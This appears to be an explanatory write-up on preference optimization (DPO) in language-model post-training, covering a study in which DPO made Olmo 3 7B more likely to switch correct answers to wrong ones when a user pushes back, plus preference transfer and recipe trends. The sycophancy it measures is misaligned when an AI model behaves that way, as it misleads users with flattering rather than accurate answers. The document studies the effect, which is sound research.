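Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that Olmo 3's DPO stage made the 7B Instruct model more sycophantic (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*). They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with one of eleven messages, such as "Are you sure?". They counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

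| Model | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 12.5% |
| After the official DPO stage | 31.6% |
| After RLVR | 33.0% |
| SFT model + DPO on delta pairs only | 38.1% |
| SFT model + DPO on GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| SFT model + DPO on delta pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |
| SFT model + more SFT, on the chosen responses | 21.3% |

Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen responses in the delta pairs, switched only 13.6% of the time, about as often as the student before DPO. Qwen3-0.6B switched 0.6% of the time. As with the bold headings, DPO amplified the difference between the teachers and raised the student's rate well above both of theirs.

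Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log of the ratio between their switching rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. This ratio can't be the only cause, because two Llama models with similar rates (26.3% for the chosen model and 24.2% for the rejected one) still raised the student's rate to 21.9%. Reversing the labels also reduced accuracy on the full question set from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because the model failed to give readable answers, so it is not a clean control.

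The sycophancy was not visible in the data. Only 4% of the pairs were multi-turn conversations, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact, none of them sycophantic. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method linked most closely to the sycophancy did not reduce it, whereas Goodfire traced harmful compliance to particular pairs. Six other preference losses, including IPO and SimPO, raised the rate of sycophancy to between 32.4% and 44.5%, so the cause is not specific to DPO's loss.

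The size of the increase depends on the challenge. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, and the rate barely changed after DPO (96.7%). Averaged over all 17 challenges of both kinds, the rate rose from 42.5% before DPO to 54.6% after it.

Other preferences can spread in a similar way. In *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), Olmo 3 7B picked pesto 27% of the time after SFT and 67% after DPO when asked to choose a sauce. Favored brands also shifted, although when 260,000 DPO pairs were searched for requests for product advice, the favored brand appeared in only three chosen answers and one rejected answer.

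### Do new recipes still use DPO?

Many leading recipes of 2026 have no DPO stage. Interconnects describes a shift toward training separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and code, then combining them into one model. For DeepSeek V4, MiMo Flash V2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, training samples responses from the final model and reduces the reverse KL from its token probabilities to those of the relevant specialist. GLM-5 goes through three stages of reinforcement learning, with distillation from its own earlier stages. The published outlines of Kimi K2.5 and MAI-Thinking-1 include reinforcement learning but no on-policy distillation.

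Lambert suspects that DPO mainly fixes small flaws left by SFT on other models' outputs, and that it therefore helps less when developers generate better-matched data. Timbers thinks fashion explains some of the move away from DPO, since few developers have published tests of dropping it. Both explanations are guesses. Lambert still expects DPO to be a cheap way to improve a new recipe.

Some smaller projects still use DPO. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), a family of Hebrew and English models, sampled 150,000 of Tülu 3's preference pairs, translated them into Hebrew and added on-policy pairs. The project used DPO only for its instruct models, because too few models shared the reasoning model's style to supply contrasting responses.

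### What transfers between models

The order of the stages has transferred well from Llama to OLMo and from 1B to 405B parameters, and so has delta learning. Training OLMo 2 7B to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's responses over Qwen 2.5 1.5B's raised its average score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for OLMo 2's own preference data. Delta learning's side effect, a higher switching rate, also transferred. Tülu 3's original DPO stage had lowered its 8B model's switching rate from 11.4% to 7.0%, but when Blank and colleagues replaced the responses with Qwen3 delta pairs, DPO raised it to 27.0%.

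A $\beta$ of 5 and a single epoch carried over from Tülu 3 8B to the 70B and 405B models and to Olmo 3. Their reuse doesn't prove that they are the best settings everywhere, since the cost of training at 405B limited tuning. The learning rate did change, from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for Tülu 3 8B to $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for the two larger models and $10^{-6}$ for Olmo 3 7B. The developers also changed the preference mix at 70B and used only mathematics problems for RLVR at 405B.

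The same training stage can affect a stronger model differently, even with similar settings. DPO raised Tülu 3's MATH score by 10.5 points at 8B and 8.6 at 70B but lowered it by 3.5 at 405B, where RLVR then raised it by 7.4. Copying a dataset also doesn't transfer the benefit of on-policy data, because one model's responses are off-policy for every other model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* applied the same recipe to other base models using OLMo 2 1B's preference pairs, so the data no longer included any responses from the model being trained.
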